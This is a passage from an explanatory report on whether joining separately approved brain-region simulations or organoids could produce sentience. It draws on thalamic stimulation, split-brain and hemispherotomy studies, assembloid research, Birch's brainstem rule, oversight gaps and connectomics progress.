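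The fifth laboratory could run a similar test more easily than a hospital can. It could inject a pulse into the visual model thousands of times, with the coupling on and off, and read every simulated neuron's response directly. If the score rose when the coupling was on, the laboratory would know that the models had started to respond as a varied, connected system.

But the cut-off of 0.31 comes from human brains and scalp electrodes, and there is no reason to expect the same number to separate conscious from unconscious software. A programmer could write a short program whose responses are varied and hard to compress, and few people would think it conscious. Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020) similarly warn in *Are There Islands of Awareness?* that measures based on adult human brains could produce both false positives and false negatives in lab-grown brain tissue.

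### Waking monkeys through the thalamus

The sleep experiment shows that communication breaks down as consciousness fades, but not whether restoring communication would restore consciousness. Michelle Redinbaugh, Yuri Saalmann and colleagues came closer to testing that in 2020. They anaesthetised macaques and sent electric current into the central lateral nucleus, a small part of the thalamus connected to much of the frontal and parietal cortex. At 50 pulses per second, the monkeys opened their eyes and moved their faces and limbs while still receiving the anaesthetic. Soon after the current stopped, they became unresponsive again.

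How much the stimulation aroused the monkeys depended on the electrode's position and the stimulation frequency. *Brain state identification and neuromodulation to promote recovery of consciousness* reproduces a map of 90 stimulation sites in one of the monkeys, showing how much stimulation at each site aroused it. During effective stimulation, activity in the deep layers of the cortex and communication between frontal and parietal areas became more like those of a waking brain.

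Later experiments suggest that stimulating the thalamus can lower consciousness as well as raise it. Redinbaugh, Afrasiabi and colleagues (2022), in *Thalamic deep brain stimulation paradigm to reduce consciousness*, note that stimulation can do either, depending on the target and the settings. The systematic review *Thalamus and consciousness* describes an experiment in which fast stimulation of the central lateral nucleus made animals more aroused, while slow stimulation made them stop what they were doing.

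A monkey that opens its eyes isn't necessarily having experiences. Another team found that stimulating the central thalamus in macaques under a different anaesthetic restored the kind of response to sounds that indicates awareness. But *A thalamic perspective of (un)consciousness in pharmacological and pathological states in humans* points out that the team didn't collect the same data while stimulating a comparison site in the ventral thalamus. The team's evidence that only the central site restores awareness is therefore weaker than its evidence about arousal.

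If anaesthesia had ended the monkeys' experiences and the current restored them, this is probably the closest any experiment has come to turning a system without a subject into one with a subject. The current was only a regular train of pulses, with none of the detailed information that a thalamus normally sends to the cortex. A few lines of code could supply such pulses to the other three models, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on keeping the thalamus model away from them. However, the pulses went into a complete monkey brain that had been conscious an hour or two earlier, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they would have the same effect on three simplified models of cortex.

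Recordings from people show in more detail what the thalamus does during perception. Zepeng Fang, Mingsha Zhang and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) studied five patients who had electrodes in their brains as part of an experimental headache treatment. The patients looked at striped patterns so faint that they saw only some of them. They reported what they saw by moving their eyes, but couldn't prepare the movement in advance, which helped the researchers separate seeing the pattern from planning the report.

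Activity in the intralaminar and medial nuclei of the thalamus differed between seen and missed patterns, and the difference was larger and appeared earlier than in the prefrontal cortex or the ventral nuclei of the thalamus. A slow rhythm in the intralaminar and medial nuclei also seemed to drive brief synchrony between the thalamus and the prefrontal cortex. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* describes a separate study that found a signal in the intralaminar thalamus when people reported seeing a faint face.

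The state of this circuit before an image appears seems to affect whether someone notices the image. *Rhythmic interactions between the mediodorsal thalamus and prefrontal cortex* reports recordings from six patients in which slow rhythms in both regions predicted success at a visual detection task. The thalamic rhythm accounted for the contribution of the prefrontal cortex.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural mechanism of conscious perception for potential clinical applications*, call the intralaminar and mediodorsal nuclei the true "gatekeepers" of conscious perception. That seems too strong for a recording study with five patients, because earlier activity doesn't necessarily cause later activity. Fang's team also compared the thalamus only with the prefrontal cortex, and not with the visual areas, where a difference might have appeared even earlier.

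The results give the fifth laboratory a reason to pay attention to the link between its thalamus and prefrontal models, as well as the links from each to the visual model. But the patients were awake throughout, and what helps a faint pattern enter the experience of someone already conscious may be different from what makes a system conscious.

### Cutting the brain in two

The corpus callosum, a bundle of about 250 million fibres, connects the left and right hemispheres. Surgeons sometimes cut it to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga found ways to test each hemisphere separately in these patients. Their tests worked because each hemisphere receives what the eyes see on the opposite side and mainly controls the opposite hand, while speech usually depends on the left.

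Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) describe a classic result in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*. A patient sees the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right, and says that only "dog" appeared. When asked to use the left hand to draw what was there, the patient draws a fire. Each hemisphere has understood its own word, but neither combines the two into a hot dog.

Outside the laboratory, these patients each seem like one person, which is a reason to doubt that the surgery turns one subject into two. *Split-Brain*, a review, reports that they generally behave normally in company and say they feel unchanged.

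Yair Pinto and colleagues strengthened the case for unity in 2017. They tested two split-brain patients, who could both report objects anywhere in view, aloud or with either hand, but couldn't compare objects on opposite sides. The team concluded that the surgery had divided perception but not consciousness. Pinto, Villa and colleagues similarly argue in *Visual integration across fixation* (2023) that automatic processes split while conscious ones stay unified.

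Gazzaniga and the neurologist Lukas Volz proposed a different explanation, called cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere picks up hints from what the other makes the body do. For example, the right hemisphere might move the eyes towards an object and the left work out the answer from the movement. Bekir's team, which includes Gazzaniga and Volz, tested three patients whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum. All three had trouble when information reached one hemisphere and the response had to come from the other. The team found no sign of the unity that Pinto had reported.

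One of these patients, TJ, said that she felt nothing in her left hand when a researcher put an object in it. Yet when a researcher touched a finger on that hand, she could use her left thumb to show exactly where. Her right hemisphere evidently had the information, but it didn't reach the hemisphere that speaks. This doesn't by itself show that a second subject felt the touch, because two subjects, one subject with two separate streams of experience, or one subject plus a lot of unconscious processing could all produce the same responses.

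Cross-cueing matters for the fifth laboratory, whatever it implies about split-brain patients, because region models could influence each other in the same way through a shared simulated body. A rule about direct links alone would not cover this indirect influence.

The surgery also leaves the lower parts of the brain connected. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* reports that some patterns of activity remain coordinated across both hemispheres after a complete cut, probably through routes below the cortex. *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation* found that fewer of the slow waves of sleep crossed between the hemispheres in such patients, but neither hemisphere slept while the other was awake. The four models could also remain joined indirectly. If a regulator made the laboratory remove every direct link between the visual and motor models,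 they would still be parts of one connected system as long as both exchanged signals with the thalamus model.

### How little connection is enough?

Bekir's team also tested a man known as BT, whose surgeon had intended to cut the whole corpus callosum. An artery became congested during the operation, and the surgeon stopped with about a centimetre of fibres left at the back (Fernandez, 2025, *New findings in split-brain science*). These fibres belong to the splenium, the part of the corpus callosum that researchers usually associate with vision. The team therefore expected BT to combine what he saw on the left and right and to fail at tasks that involved touch or language, but he passed all of them.

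In the clearest comparison, a researcher touched a patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate the place either on the same hand or on the matching finger of the other hand. Guesses would be right 20 or 25 per cent of the time, depending on how the patient responded.

| Patient | Corpus callosum | Correct on the same hand | Correct on the other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
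| NR | Completely cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | Completely cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ | Completely cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

Brain scans matched the behaviour. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, 2025) found that activity in the two hemispheres remained widely coordinated in patients who kept some of these fibres, even when only a centimetre was left. Only patients with a complete cut showed large-scale disruption.

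BT's case shows that the effects of coupling between the hemispheres don't shrink in proportion as a surgeon reduces it. A surgeon can cut most of the connection without any effect that bedside tests detect, but cutting the last centimetre seems to make a large difference. Bekir and colleagues suggest there may be a threshold. They point to an earlier patient, JKN, who had some of the usual deficits and may have kept less of the splenium than BT.

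This is discouraging for anyone hoping to set a safe limit on the coupling between brain models. A small fraction of the natural connection was enough for everything the team measured, and nobody knows how much smaller it could have been. But if the remaining centimetre held a tenth of the 250 million fibres, BT still had 25 million, far more than the number of neurons in the four permitted models described earlier.

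Time since surgery may have mattered as much as the number of fibres. Bekir and colleagues first tested BT almost six years after his operation, whereas some earlier patients with only the splenium left had deficits when tested within six months of theirs. The team thinks BT's brain probably reorganised itself to send many kinds of information through the remaining fibres. But nobody tested him soon after the operation, so he may never have had the deficits.

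If reorganisation is the explanation, it would apply only to models that can learn. Two models with fixed weights could not find new uses for a narrow link, but models that undergo joint training could, so a regulator who measured their link on the day of connection might underestimate how much it would eventually carry.

The university's headline that a few fibres can "unify consciousness" goes further than the tests, which measured whether information crossed from one hemisphere to the other. BT is also only one man, and he completed just five or ten trials in some tests.

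### Cortex on its own

Each hemisphere of a split-brain patient is still connected to a thalamus, sense organs and muscles. Hemispherotomy is an operation that disconnects a hemisphere from almost all of these but leaves it in the skull. The disconnected hemisphere is therefore the closest human counterpart to a model of cortex running alone.

Bayne and colleagues approach the possibility of an island of awareness through less extreme cases. People who go blind can still have visual dreams, so visual experience doesn't require working eyes. People with locked-in syndrome are conscious although they can move little except their eyes. In severe cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves, patients lose all movement and much of their sensation, and can appear to be brain-dead. Some who recover remember being vividly conscious. If consciousness can survive the loss of all movement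 and much sensation, perhaps it can also survive the loss of all sensation.

This seems persuasive for a whole brain that has lost its body, but less so for a disconnected hemisphere. Those patients all kept a thalamus and a brainstem, which help keep the cortex awake, and the disconnected hemisphere is cut off from both.

Bayne and colleagues distinguish two roles that the structures beneath the cortex might have, and whether that loss ends consciousness depends on which role they play. The structures might only cause consciousness, as lightning can cause a forest fire. Just as a cigarette could start the same fire, some other source of stimulation might make an isolated cortex conscious. Alternatively, activity in those structures might be part of what consciousness consists of, in which case no stimulation could make cortex alone conscious.

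*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* examined activity in the disconnected tissue. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of ten children before and after surgery. The surgery disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children and a large area towards the back of one hemisphere in the other three. The later recordings were made between about seven months and three years after surgery, while the children were awake.

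The researchers measured how steeply the signal's power fell from slow to fast rhythms. A steeper fall usually goes with lower levels of consciousness. After surgery, the fall became steeper on the disconnected side in all ten children, reaching values typical of deep non-REM sleep. The other side stayed close to normal wakefulness, even though it had also lost its link to the opposite hemisphere. The steepening therefore seems to come mainly from losing input from below the cortex.

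The result makes it less likely that these hemispheres are conscious, but doesn't rule it out. People woken repeatedly from non-REM sleep in studies reported dreams between 12 and 45 per cent of the time. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are conscious despite having strong slow waves.

*Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* provides some evidence on the other side. It analysed scans of eight disconnected hemispheres and found coordinated activity in a network that is usually active when people daydream or remember. However, this activity can also persist in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. The perturbational complexity index might help settle the question, but measuring it means sending pulses into tissue that is prone to seizures, which is risky.

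Surgically isolated cortex, the nearest real equivalent of a single-region model, looks deeply asleep. This supports permitting such models, but the support is stronger for those that run without stand-ins for the region's missing inputs, which are less useful. Modellers usually try to make a region behave as it does in a working brain. The motor cortex simulation, for instance, receives stand-in signals for its missing inputs, including those from the thalamus. If those inputs are only a cause of consciousness, good stand-ins could replace them, and the sleeplike state of isolated cortex would be weak evidence about a simulation that has them.

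The size of an isolated piece of cortex also affects its activity. Bayne and colleagues describe experiments on slabs of animal cortex cut off from the rest of the brain. A slab of 10 by 6 millimetres became active about once every 10 to 30 seconds. In a slab of 30 by 20 millimetres, activity rose and fell about once a second, as it does in dreamless sleep. The larger slab behaved differently but still did not resemble a waking brain, and the same might be true of several models of cortex joined together.

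### Linking two brains

Doctors can temporarily put one hemisphere to sleep by injecting a drug into the artery that supplies it. Studies of this procedure, and of people who have lost a hemisphere, suggest that one hemisphere is enough for consciousness. Yet when both hemispheres are awake and connected, there seems to be only one person. So joining two systems that could each support a subject doesn't always produce two subjects.

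Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins born in Canada in 2006, are joined at the head, and scans show a bridge of tissue between one girl's thalamus and the other's. In one medical test, doctors covered one twin's eyes, flashed a light in front of her sister's, and recorded a response in the visual areas of both brains. This is good evidence that signals cross the bridge, though it doesn't show what either girl experienced.

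Most of the striking claims about the twins come from their family and from journalists. Susan Dominus reported in *The New York Times Magazine* in 2011 that Tatiana, who dislikes ketchup, had tried to scrape it off her tongue while Krista was eating it. The family has also described one twin identifying an object that only the other could see. These stories fit the documented anatomy, and it would be surprising if they were all mistaken. But the twins are always together and know each other well, so one could pick up cues from the other's movements or voice. No published experiment seems to have ruled that out.

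These observations can't settle whether the twins share some of the very same experiences, as Cochrane thinks, or have separate but similar ones. Either way, they have different tastes, sometimes disagree, and appear to be two people. So a connection through the thalamus, present since before birth, can carry sensory information between two brains without merging them into one subject. The fifth laboratory couldn't assume that connecting its models through the thalamus would produce exactly one subject, or any subject at all.

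The twins can't show whether the connection would create a subject where there was none, because each twin's brain could presumably be conscious by itself. The same limitation applies to the experiment that most resembles the fifth laboratory's software. In 2015, Miguel Pais-Vieira, Miguel Nicolelis and colleagues connected the brains of four adult rats. Electrodes recorded from neurons in the rats' cortex, a computer converted the activity into patterns of electrical pulses, and other electrodes delivered the pulses to the touch area of another rat's cortex.

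The researchers arranged the rats differently for each problem. In some tasks the rats had to synchronise their brain activity to get water, and in another, information about a touch passed from one rat to the next. The networks could sort patterns, store information and make simple weather forecasts from data that the computer had turned into pulses. The networks performed as well as single rats or better.

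This shows that artificial links can carry usable information between living brains, even through a few electrodes and a crude code, but not that the four rats became one subject. Groups often do better than individuals without sharing a mind. If three people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they guess independently, a majority vote will be right 64.8 per cent of the time. If the four joined models outperformed each model alone at some task, the regulator would likewise learn only that the connection was useful.

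## What does lab-grown brain tissue, joined region by region, show?

Lab-grown tissue comes closer to the fifth laboratory's plan than Nicolelis's experiment did, because his four rats each had a complete brain before anyone linked them. A neural organoid is a ball of living tissue, usually a few millimetres across, grown from stem cells to resemble one part of the nervous system. An assembloid is made by joining organoids that resemble different parts, which laboratories have done since at least 2017. They grow each region separately before joining it to the others, so a committee could in principle approve every organoid without considering the assembloid.

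### How researchers join the tissue

Researchers turn skin or blood cells from volunteers into stem cells, which can develop into almost any type of cell. They add chemical signals in a different sequence for each region, so that the stem cells grow into organoids of cortex, for example, or spinal cord. Then they place the organoids side by side. Over the following weeks, the organoids fuse, and their neurons send fibres into the neighbouring tissue and form synapses there.

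Unlike the fifth laboratory, these researchers don't have to choose connection weights. Sergiu Pașca, the Stanford scientist who pioneered the method, says his team needn't know how the circuits assemble if it makes the parts and puts them together correctly (quoted in Goldman 2025, *By re-creating neural pathway in dish, Stanford Medicine research may speed pain*). But *Organizers in a dish* points out that this "plug-and-play" approach loses some of the detail of natural development, and probably affects the areas between regions and the boundaries that form there.

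Researchers can also influence which way the connections run. *Spatially defined axonal guidance in neural organoids with micropatterned microfluidic channels* describes channels whose asymmetric shape steers fibres from one organoid towards another over hundreds of micrometres. Tissue laboratories therefore have something like the choice between one-way connections and feedback.

### A pain pathway in four parts

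In April 2025, Ji-il Kim, Kent Imaizumi, Pașca and colleagues published *Human assembloid model of the ascending neural sensory pathway* in *Nature*. Their assembloid reproduces the route that signals take from the skin to the brain. It joins four organoids. The first resembles a dorsal root ganglion, a cluster of sensory neurons beside the spinal cord. The others resemble the spinal cord, the thalamus and the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and other bodily sensations.

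Each organoid was just under 2.5 millimetres across and had close to a million cells. About 100 days after the team lined them up, they had fused into a chain about a centimetre long, with nearly 4 million cells. An adult human brain has over 42,000 times as many cells.

By then, waves of activity were starting spontaneously in the sensory organoid and passing through the spinal and thalamic organoids to the cortical one. Applying capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies burn, to the sensory organoid triggered waves immediately.

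The team then altered Nav1.7, a protein that sensory neurons use when they fire. Some mutations in this protein make people extremely sensitive to pain, while others leave them unable to feel it. Waves were more frequent in assembloids with the mutation that increases sensitivity. When the team disabled the protein, the sensory neurons still fired in response to a pain-inducing chemical, but the coordinated waves through the rest of the chain disappeared.

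Testing the disabled sensory organoid by itself would have shown its neurons responding to the chemical, but could easily have missed the loss of coordination. This is good evidence that joining living models of separate brain regions can produce activity that tests of the separate models don't reveal, but it isn't evidence that the joined tissue feels anything.

### Why detecting a painful stimulus is not feeling pain

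Nociception, the detection of harmful stimuli, can occur without pain. When a surgeon cuts a patient under general anaesthetic, the cut sets off signals in the patient's nerves and spinal cord, but the patient feels nothing. Pain can also occur without a harmful stimulus, as when people feel pain in a limb they have lost.

Pașca says his assembloids don't feel pain, because they lack the other brain centres that would have to process the signals before they became unpleasant. Kirsty Bannister, a pain researcher, agrees in The Scientist's *Neural assembloids recreate a key pain sensing circuit in a dish* that they cannot model the experience of pain. She notes that they lack the descending pathway, through which the brain changes how the spinal cord handles these signals.

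Pașca and Bannister are probably right about this tissue, but their reasons concern what it lacks, so they offer little reassurance about an assembloid with more parts. Scientists have good reasons to add those parts, and Bannister would like to see a model with pathways in both directions. When Pașca explained to Goldman why his team had to watch all four organoids at once, he said that the brain is "more than the sum of its parts".

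The lack of a body would not rule out pain either. Birch uses the example of phantom pain to argue that an organoid might develop versions of the brain's pain circuits without their usual inputs. Something in its surroundings could then activate those circuits unpredictably.

### How joining changes the parts

In the pain pathway, joining most strikingly changed how activity spread. Joining can also change the tissue itself. *Electrophysiological Properties of Human Cortical Organoids* describes an early experiment in which researchers fused thalamic organoids with cortical ones. About half of the thalamic neurons tested could fire in both fused and unfused organoids, but the neurons in the fused organoids fired faster.

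In 2025, Masatoshi Nishimura, Fumitaka Osakada and colleagues fused thalamic and cortical organoids to look for effects on the cortex. According to Nagoya University's *Reproduced human neural circuits show the crucial role of the thalamus*, fibres grew in both directions and formed synapses. The cortical half had a more mature pattern of gene activity than a cortical organoid grown alone. Waves of activity spread from the thalamic half into the cortical half, where two types of neuron that send fibres to the thalamus fired in synchrony. A third type, which sends its fibres elsewhere, showed no synchrony.

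These connections can also change with use. *Synaptic plasticity in human thalamocortical assembloids* reports that researchers could lastingly strengthen and weaken synapses in both directions between thalamic and cortical tissue. The assembloid is therefore a living example of feedback coupling with adjustable weights. A permit for the cortical organoid would be out of date once a thalamus was attached, because the cortical tissue then developed differently, much as a permit for a visual model would be out of date after joint training.

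Kshirsagar, Mnatsakanyan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University joined a wider range of tissue in *Multi‐Region Brain Organoids Integrating Cerebral, Mid‐Hindbrain, and Endothelial Systems* (2025). They grew one organoid resembling the cerebrum, another resembling the midbrain and hindbrain, and a third made of cells that form blood vessels. They fused the three on day 20 and kept the combined organoid until day 60. It had 6 to 7 million neurons, according to Popular Science's *Biomedical engineers grow whole-brain organoid*.

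The term "whole-brain" overstates how closely the tissue resembles a brain. The tissue contained cells from 80 per cent of the groups that the team identified when it combined its data with data from human embryos about four to six weeks after fertilisation. The comparison was based on which genes the cells use, so it does not show whether they are arranged as they would be in a brain. Kshirsagar and colleagues acknowledge that the tissue lacks long-range fibres and a complete network of blood vessels.

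They recorded its electrical activity from day 35 to day 65. Over that time, the neurons fired more often and in more frequent bursts. The team concluded that the regions were working together and that the resulting networks were more complex than those of any single region. The evidence for this seems weak, because midbrain and hindbrain tissue grown without the cerebral part showed the same two increases. Differences between the kinds of organoid on a measure of network activity also weren't statistically significant. Joining had a clearer effect on the development of the hindbrain, where some intermediate cell types appeared only when the vessel-forming tissue was present.

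### Are organoids too simple to matter?

Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who works with Pașca, thinks organoids are too small to be brains and, more importantly, lack the right architecture. In Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026), he compares them to a broom closet or a stairwell, which nobody would call a skyscraper. Alysson Muotri of the University of California, San Diego, is among the few experts who think organoids may already be conscious in "their own way".

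Sceptics also point out that an organoid normally has no senses, no means of acting on the world and no body to regulate, unless researchers transplant it into an animal. Birch adds that it lacks a working blood supply, which a human brain needs for any thought or experience. Without one, oxygen can soak only a few millimetres into the tissue, which also limits how large an organoid can grow. Several laboratories are trying to solve this by adding blood vessels.

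Greely's comparison works for a single organoid, but it would be a poor defence of a region-by-region rule, because skyscrapers contain many closets and stairwells, and the way builders arrange and connect them is what makes a skyscraper. Greely isn't worried yet, but he says that an assembloid of 20 carefully chosen organoids could be about the size of a mouse brain, and that we are fairly sure mice feel pain. Today's organoids can contain 1 to 2 million neurons, so 20 of them could have 20 to 40 million, compared with about 70 million in a mouse brain. Governments regulate experiments that hurt mice, but Greely says of organoids that "there's nobody to regulate them."

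Joining regions has already weakened one of the sceptics' arguments. *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, the 2026 report of the Asilomar Conference that Greely and Pașca organised, gives the lack of connections between thalamus and cortex as a reason to doubt that current organoids are conscious. A cortical organoid grown alone lacks these connections, but the Nagoya assembloid has them in both directions.

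### Birch's five positions

Scientists disagree about which brain mechanisms produce sentience. Birch thinks they could still agree on which answers are reasonable, and he proposes five with enough evidence to matter in practical decisions. The table lists them from the narrowest view of which animals are sentient to the widest. Its last column applies them to the fifth laboratory's system, assuming that an accurate simulation could be sentient. The neocortex is the layered outer part of a mammal's brain.

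| Position | What sentience requires | Could the four joined mouse models be sentient? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mechanisms that only primates have, for example in part of the prefrontal cortex | No, because they model a mouse |
| 2 | Mechanisms that only the mammalian neocortex has | Possibly |
| 3 | The neocortex in mammals, or something with a similar function in other animals, such as birds | Possibly |
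| 4 | Structures beneath the cortex, especially the midbrain, which only vertebrates have | No, because they have no midbrain |
| 5 | The structures in position 4, or something with a similar function in other animals, such as insects | Only if some other part did the midbrain's job |

Birch leaves out theories that say experience requires language, because people who temporarily lose their language after a brain injury can often describe afterwards what they experienced. He also leaves out the idea that a spinal cord could be sentient by itself. He excludes the full version of integrated information theory as too speculative, since it implies that even a kidney organoid, or some part of it, has a form of consciousness. Supporters of that theory would object, so the agreement Birch hopes for doesn't include everyone in the field.

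Birch calls a system a sentience candidate, meaning that its sentience is a realistic possibility, if at least one of the five positions implies that it is sentient. None of the five implies this for a patient whose brainstem has permanently stopped working, which is why doctors may remove organs from registered donors in that condition. Birch considers it reckless or negligent to expose a sentience candidate to a risk of suffering without asking what precautions would be proportionate.

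Theories that centre on the midbrain usually attribute sentience to more species than theories that centre on the cortex. But most organoids are made of cortical tissue and have no midbrain, so cortex-centred theories give more reason for concern about them. A regulator therefore can't be cautious about every kind of system by adopting the theory that attributes sentience to the most species.

Birch takes the cortex-centred concern seriously partly because of a 2019 experiment in which Cleber Trujillo, Muotri and colleagues kept cortical organoids alive for ten months and recorded their activity every week. Bursts of synchronised firing became stronger and more frequent, and the gaps between them became less regular, as happens in babies born early. The researchers had trained a statistical model to estimate developmental age from brain waves, using data only from premature babies. It could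 also estimate the age of organoids older than 25 weeks better than chance.

Birch calls this a wake-up call but stresses that it doesn't mean an organoid is equivalent to a baby's brain. The model tested for similarities and would have missed many differences. The result still shows that tissue from a single region can change a great deal after a committee approves it, even if nobody joins it to anything.

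### The brainstem rule

Supporters of all five positions can agree that a human cannot be sentient without a working brainstem, the part of the brain just above the spinal cord. They disagree about whether the midbrain, the brainstem's upper part, generates experience or whether the brainstem only keeps the cortex active. Birch compares the latter role to that of a computer's power cable.

From this common ground he derives the brainstem rule, under which a neural organoid is a sentience candidate if it "develops or innervates" a working brainstem, meaning one that controls arousal and makes the tissue alternate between sleep and waking. A functional equivalent of a brainstem, even an artificial one, is enough, and the organoid's size makes no difference.

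To innervate something is to grow nerve fibres into it, so including this word makes the rule cover connections as well as parts. A cortical organoid that wasn't a sentience candidate could become one when its fibres reached a working brainstem, even if the brainstem came from another laboratory or from an animal. Without the word, the rule wouldn't apply to such an organoid, because each laboratory could truthfully report that its own cortical organoid had never developed a brainstem.

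Birch bases both verbs on real experiments. In 2021, researchers reported that brain organoids had spontaneously developed optic vesicles, the structures from which eyes form. In an earlier study, a team grew organoids for a year and placed them beside a mouse's spinal cord with muscle attached. Fibres from the organoids grew into the cord and made the muscle contract. Other researchers have built a similar route from human tissue. *Brain organoids as models of extracellular vesicle–mediated human neural communication* describes their assembloids, in which cortical neurons connect to spinal neurons that connect to muscle.

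Birch imagines someone repeating the mouse experiment with the animal's entire brainstem. He would treat the result as a sentience candidate for consistency, because we already apply the same caution to people born with a brainstem but almost no cortex.

Because Birch's rule also counts artificial equivalents, a laboratory could not avoid it by using an electronic device to regulate an organoid's activity as a brainstem would, then arguing that it had added no brain tissue. With the two provisions together, a regulator could check for a brainstem or a substitute, and for other tissue connected to it, without reviewing every possible combination of organoids.

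For a type of organoid that qualifies, Birch suggests either a ban, temporary or indefinite, or a licensing system like the one Britain uses for animal experiments. Under licensing, researchers would have to explain why simpler tissue without a brainstem wouldn't serve their purpose. He opposes a ban on all organoid research, partly because organoids could replace some animal experiments.

None of the assembloids described above seems to meet the rule's conditions. The pain pathway assembloid has no brainstem. The Johns Hopkins organoid contains midbrain and hindbrain cells, but Kshirsagar and colleagues report no sleep–wake cycles, and the tissue resembles that of an embryo far too young to have them. Still, the experiment shows that an ordinary research laboratory can attach this kind of tissue to a model of the cerebrum.

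### Applying the rule to the four models

Birch wrote the rule for organoids, so applying it to software extends it. None of the four models includes a brainstem, and joining them would not add one, so the rule doesn't make the fifth laboratory's system a sentience candidate.

But the system could follow this rule and still be a sentience candidate. Birch treats a brainstem as sufficient but not necessary for being a candidate, and he expects that other theories may provide other routes. Positions 2 and 3 could provide such a route here. The rule addresses the most widely accepted danger, but not disputed ones such as the link between the thalamus and the visual cortex, which dendritic integration theory treats as crucial.

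The rule also allows artificial equivalents, which raises a harder problem. Suppose the fifth laboratory wants its models to behave like a mouse that sleeps and wakes, and writes a short program that makes all the simulated neurons more responsive for some hours and less responsive for others. The program regulates arousal and produces a sleep–wake cycle, so it might count as an artificial brainstem under the rule's wording. But it doesn't bring information together, as the midbrain does according to theories that centre on it.

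On the cortex-centred views, however, a brainstem may do no more than keep the cortex awake. A timer might do this too, much as regular pulses to the thalamus roused the anaesthetised macaques. A cautious regulator should therefore count the timer as a possible substitute for a brainstem, even though the theories Birch uses to justify the rule give little support for doing so.

### Who reviews the combinations?

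Stanford Medicine's *Considering assembloids and organoids* reports that nearly 70 people attended the Asilomar meeting in California in November 2025, including neuroscientists, philosophers, lawyers, journal editors and patient advocates. Presenters explained that current assembloids typically join two to four types of organoid and that nothing prevents researchers from joining more. The parts don't have to form a simple chain. The Transmitter's *Assembloids illuminate circuit-level changes linked to autism, neurodevelopment* shows activity in an assembloid that Pașca's laboratory built to study a circuit that runs from the cortex through two deeper structures and back to the cortex.

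The committees that oversee such work review one protocol at a time at a single institution, so they typically can't track the combined progress of many laboratories. One working group at the meeting observed that nobody knows how much neural organoid research is taking place, because no central record exists. The guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research, which many committees follow, require researchers only to report work on organoids in a dish, however complex the organoids are. The last substantial revision, in 2021, didn't fully address assembloids.

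Participants proposed triggers for compulsory ethical review, based on combinations of size, complexity and function. They also suggested comparing organoids with simple animals that show signs of sentience, and watching for warning signs such as sustained rhythms of activity. If a trigger applied to the finished assembloid, four organoids could meet it together even though none would meet it alone. A similar trigger could apply to joined software.

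The meeting didn't agree on any thresholds, and the report leaves the theory behind them to academics, who would continue that work while guidelines are written. The working groups generally preferred guidance to binding regulation. Patient advocates said they didn't want research to slow down but wanted confidence that it was responsible. Because the triggers are still only an outline, a laboratory can for now add a fifth type of organoid to a four-part assembloid without setting one off.

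### Where the comparison with software fails

We know that living human neurons can support consciousness, because they do in us. We have no such proof for software, and integrated information theory implies that ordinary computers could not be conscious no matter what they simulated. A sentient assembloid would therefore not show that joined programs could be sentient.

Some of the best reasons for doubting that assembloids are sentient don't apply to software either. Pașca's assembloids correspond to an early phase of fetal development, whereas Wang and colleagues trained their digital twins on mice that could already run and watch videos. A program needs no blood supply, so the few-millimetre limit doesn't apply to it, and programmers can give it simulated senses and a simulated body.

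Joined software would also be easier to undo, because engineers who haven't retrained the models can set the coupling strengths to zero. Cutting a fused assembloid apart wouldn't return its organoids to their earlier state, because they have grown into each other. But researchers have to grow each assembloid separately, which takes months, while the fifth laboratory could make a thousand more joined systems by copying files once it had one that worked.

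## How close is connectomics to the whole mouse cortex?

A connectome covering all four regions would help the fifth laboratory join its models realistically, but nobody has one for the mouse. The largest map so far covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, less than 1 per cent of the whole cortex. Several groups want to map far more, but checking such maps for errors costs much more than imaging the tissue.

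### From tissue to wiring diagram

The MICrONS project made the cubic-millimetre map from the brain of a single mouse (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025, *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*). Mapping destroys the tissue, so the team first recorded the neurons' activity while the mouse was alive. They showed it videos and watched its visual cortex through a microscope, using a protein in the neurons that glows when they are active. In 14 sessions over about a week, they recorded an estimated 75,909 excitatory neurons, the kind that tend to make other neurons fire.

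Unstained brain tissue shows little contrast under an electron microscope, so researchers treat it with heavy metals such as osmium, which collect in cell membranes and make the outlines of cells visible. A machine then cut the MICrONS block into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick, more than a thousand times thinner than a hair. People watched the machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it if it was about to ruin several slices in a row, because losing consecutive slices can make it impossible to follow the thinnest fibres across the gap. Five automated electron microscopes spent about six months photographing the slices and produced 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes) of images.

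Software aligned about 95 million image tiles, and neural networks followed each cell from slice to slice to reconstruct its shape. The networks also detected 524 million synapses. In small hand-marked samples, they detected 89 per cent of the synapses, and about 96 per cent of their detections were real.

Then people had to correct the tracing, because the software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or fuses several into one. At first, it had fused 17,753 neurons into 7,050 objects. By September 2024, people and error-correcting programs had made more than a million edits, but the team had proofread the axons (output fibres) of only 1,433 neurons, and not all of those to their full length. Each axon takes between 100 and 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week, so one axon can take from a day to two and a half weeks.

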